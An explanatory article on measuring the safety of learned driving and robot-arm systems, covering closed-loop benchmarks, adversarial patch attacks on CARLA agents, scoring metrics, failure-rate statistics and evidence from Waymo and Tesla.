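Dangerous closed-loop scenes can reverse planners' open-loop ranking. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, SparseDrive had a lower path error (0.61 m) than VAD (0.72 m) or UniAD (0.73 m). In NeuroNCAP's closed-loop scenes, where another vehicle is on a collision course, SparseDrive crashed most often, in 93.9% of runs, compared with 92.5% for VAD and 88.6% for UniAD. These differences in crash rate are small.

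### How the rest of the system changes the result

A network's collision rate can depend heavily on how its planned path is processed before the car follows it. Zhang, Song and colleagues also ran the NeuroNCAP test with a post-processing step that adjusts this path. VAD's collision rate fell from 92.5% to 50.7%, and UniAD's from 88.6% to 68.7%. Post-processing therefore reversed which network crashed less often, and it could also reverse a comparison between two training methods.

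Results from different studies are even harder to compare. SparseDrive's collision rate of 93.9% is far above the 52.7% and 28.0% given earlier for the same planner on NeuroNCAP before retraining, presumably because the scenes or the software around the planner differed.

A controller can also cancel a perception error completely. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, by placing printed patterns in the simulated scene. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Those designed to steer it off course changed the planned direction of two, TCP and NEAT, but both cars stayed in their lanes.

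TCP and NEAT both compare the network's plan with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS direction if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched off this rule in TCP, the attack took the car out of its lane. NEAT still turned correctly without the rule, probably because of how its controller converts a path into steering. In at least 30% of locations in the test town, TCP's GPS rule alone would make a steering attack impossible.

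If adversarial training made TCP's network immune to these patterns, the network's robust accuracy would rise, but a closed-loop steering test would show no benefit because the rule was already preventing the harm. In an agent without the rule, the same training might prevent a crash.

The rule could overrule a correct swerve, because a GPS route doesn't show a parked car or a closed lane. Wong and colleagues cite earlier work in which such rules caused errors in ordinary driving. They tested in only two locations, with a simulator's GPS signal. The stopping attacks also succeeded, and an unexpected stop may be harmless in a car park but very dangerous on a freeway.

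Some failures in closed-loop tests are not caused by perception errors. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) gave a planner the true positions of all nearby objects, and it still failed about 16% of the scenarios in Bench2Drive. To find out why, they moved a roadworks obstacle into the opposite lane, and the planner swerved as if the obstacle were still in its own lane. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in the road, it planned a path straight through the sign. The planner had learned a fixed response to cones, which robust training of the perception network would not fix.

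### Driving scores, infractions and harm

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed, R, by a penalty for every infraction:

driving score = R × 0.5^a × 0.6^b × 0.65^c × 0.7^d × 0.8^e

Here a, b and c are the numbers of collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, and d and e are the numbers of red lights and stop signs the car ran. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle scores 60, and a second such collision lowers the score to 36. A gentle bump counts the same as a collision at full speed.

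Because the penalties multiply, a car can score higher by stopping early. Suppose a car hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route. If it stops for good after 2 km, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2. If it finishes, it scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore use a normalized score on CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 km. The effect is much weaker on Bench2Drive's 150 m routes, but small errors also have little time to build up on such short routes.

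Infraction counts on their own can be just as misleading. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two driving agents in closed loop with disturbed camera images. Under severe, continuous interference, TransFuser covered only 0.26% of a 1,130 m route, or about 3 m. It left its lane and got stuck, but its infraction penalty was a perfect 1.0, because none of the listed infractions had occurred.

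The other agent, Interfuser, has a safety controller that limits risky actions. It usually lost less of its score than TransFuser did, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to this controller. But even with undisturbed images, it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. With moderate continuous interference, it finished the route without an infraction and scored 100. This does not show that interference makes a car safer, because the study used one route and reports a single score for each setting, and one collision more or less changes that score a great deal.

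NeuroNCAP's score does take severity into account. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

4 × max(0, 1 − v/v₀)

where v is the impact speed and v₀ the impact speed if the car had done nothing. SparseDrive had the highest collision rate of the three planners above, but it scored 0.92 against UniAD's 0.73. The averages imply that it reduced impact speed by about 16% when it crashed, while UniAD reduced it by about 5%. Whether SparseDrive was safer therefore depends on how one weighs a few more collisions against gentler ones, and researchers should report both numbers.

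*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures task success and harm separately for robot arms. It adds one hazard to an ordinary tabletop scene, such as a knife or a cup that the arm could knock over, while keeping the task possible. A search then moves the object up to ten times, stopping if the arm does something unsafe. The test covers single dangerous events, repeated ones such as bumping an object again and again, and actions that become dangerous only after an earlier one.

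In these scenes, the more capable models were also more dangerous. OpenVLA completed 39.1% of the tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of runs, while π0.5 completed 62.1% and behaved unsafely in 95.5%. In most unsafe runs, the arm finished the task or at least handled the right objects, so the harm didn't come mainly from models that had broken down. The more capable models were probably more dangerous because an arm has to move toward its target before it can hit something on the way. If robust training improves an arm's ability to finish tasks, it could also increase this kind of harm.

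These percentages measure how easily a search can find a dangerous scene, not how often an arm would encounter one. The added hazards also led to unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials on a physical arm that normally succeeded in over 90%, with ten trials per task. In simulation, a monitor trained on the unsafe runs reduced unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% on familiar tasks and from 98.3% to 46.7% on new ones, but it also lowered ordinary task success by about 4 and 10 percentage points respectively.

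### The statistics of rare failures

If a robot fails with probability p in each run, and runs are independent, the chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this outcome at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | the retrained Passat in one weather condition |
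| 7 | 35% | the laser-guided follower with standard training |
| 200 | 1.5% | the best driving networks in VISTA |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

The crash rate implied by a bound of 1.5% per run depends on how long a run lasts. With the seven-second runs that Mallak and Maalouf used, the bound would allow a crash about every eight minutes of driving. Bounding the rate of fatal crashes takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of US drivers.

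The formula also assumes that the test runs are a random sample of the conditions the robot will face. Two hundred successful daytime runs in summer do not establish an upper limit on the failure rate at night. Runs on the same stretch of road are not fully independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs would.

Showing that one training method is safer than another takes even more runs. Researchers need about 430 independent runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the crash rate from 10% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, they need about 4,700. The studies of physical robots described so far are much smaller, so they can detect only very large effects, such as the Passat's improvement in mud and glare.

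### Adversarial testing platforms

Researchers can find failures much faster by deliberately making test scenes dangerous. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this in two passes over the same recorded traffic. In the first pass, other vehicles follow their recorded paths while the platform records the path of the planner being tested. Before the second pass, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for another vehicle, and the platform picks one that is plausible and smooth but leads to an early collision with the planner's path from the first pass. A generative model turns each traffic situation into camera images, so the platform can also test planners trained on real images.

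Across 500 traffic segments, adversarial traffic roughly halved the share that each planner completed. UniAD fell from 86.7% in normal traffic to 39.8%, and VAD fell from 80.6% to 40.8%, so UniAD lost its lead.

The generated images limit what one can conclude about perception. UniAD's object-detection score was 37.9 on real images but only 18.5 on generated ones. Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the other vehicles rather than the images. The same generator supplied the images in both kinds of traffic, so the drop in performance between the two does come from the traffic. But a planner that detects objects poorly may also be worse at avoiding a collision, so these planners might do better with real cameras. They also received a new image only every half second. The selection method also doesn't check whether the car could have avoided the collision, which Seyam and colleagues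 checked with their escape solver.

Adversarial tests don't give a crash rate for ordinary use, because dangerous scenes are far more common in the test than on the road. Suppose a training method cuts crashes in aggressive cut-ins from 60% to 40% but raises crashes in all other segments from 0.01% to 0.03%. If one segment in 10,000 contains such a cut-in, the overall rate rises from about 1.6 to 3.4 crashes per 10,000 segments. An adversarial test would show only the improvement. Developers need adversarial tests to find weaknesses and representative tests to check whether the fixes make the car safer overall.

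Wong and colleagues propose a public leaderboard where some teams submit attacks and others submit driving agents. It would let researchers compare defences under the same conditions and with complete agents. The organisers would have to keep adding new attacks, since teams would soon train on a fixed set.

### Evidence from public roads

Only large fleets drive far enough to measure rare injuries directly. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how well the human comparison matches Waymo's roads and conditions. Still, a difference this large over so many miles is strong evidence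 that a car with learned perception can be safer than a human driver where Waymo operates.

A low average can hide failures in unusual situations. According to the same report, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several had entered a construction closure. One tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. The company says there were no collisions or injuries, so these events wouldn't appear in its injury statistics. They are still dangerous, and similar failures in several cars suggest a weakness across the whole fleet.

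The main US investigation of camera-based driving in poor visibility concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

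KSL's news report *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* says that NHTSA must complete the upgraded probe before it can seek a recall. The agency was still gathering evidence in July 2026. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, comparisons between software versions, and detection distances in fog, smoke and glare. It treats ordinary rain and darkness separately because wipers and headlights can deal with them.

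To calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, NHTSA would need to know how far the cars drove in poor visibility with the system switched on, and for comparison, how often human drivers crash in the same conditions. The count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for relevant crashes.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a training method. Waymo's cars differ from human-driven cars in their sensors, maps, planning software, speed and routes, as well as in how their networks were trained. Tesla's results also depend on how quickly the driver takes over. Software updates often change several components at once, and companies rarely publish how they trained each version. Tesla estimated that a later update to its system for detecting poor visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes. Even if that is right, the update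 concerned detecting poor visibility and warning the driver, so the estimate doesn't show whether different training would have helped the network detect the vehicle ahead.

### An experiment that would isolate the training

To measure the effect of robust training, researchers would have to change the training and keep everything else the same. A suitable experiment could work as follows:

1. Train one group of networks in the standard way and another with the robust method, using the same network design, recordings and number of training steps.
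2. Train at least five networks per group from different random starting points.
3. Run every network in the same simulated scenes, with the real inference delay and the same controller. Include ordinary conditions, natural shifts that were absent from training, and attacks.
4. Repeat the runs with safety rules and post-processing switched off, to see whether they hide a difference between the networks.
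5. Record collisions, impact speeds and departures from the lane, as well as completed routes.
6. Repeat a smaller set of scenes with a real car on a closed track, without telling the safety driver which network is in control.

The number of trained networks can matter more than the number of runs. Suppose the crash rate varies between networks in each group with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five networks per group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is then at least 2 × √(2/5) ≈ 1.3 points, however many runs are made.

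Testing both networks on the same scenes makes the comparison more precise and can reveal new dangers. Suppose a standard network and a robust one each drive through the same 1,000 scenes. Both crash in 20 scenes, the standard network alone crashes in another 30, and the robust network alone crashes in another 10. The robust network lowers the crash rate from 5% to 3%, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. But it also crashes in ten scenes that the standard network handled safely, and engineers should find out why before they use it.

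If the robust network did at least as well as the standard one in simulation and on the track, a company with a large fleet could randomly assign the two networks to otherwise identical cars. Suppose the standard network leads to one injury crash per million miles and the robust one to half as many. The company would need roughly 47 million miles per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A university laboratory could not drive that far, but Waymo's cars had already driven several times that distance by the middle of 2026.
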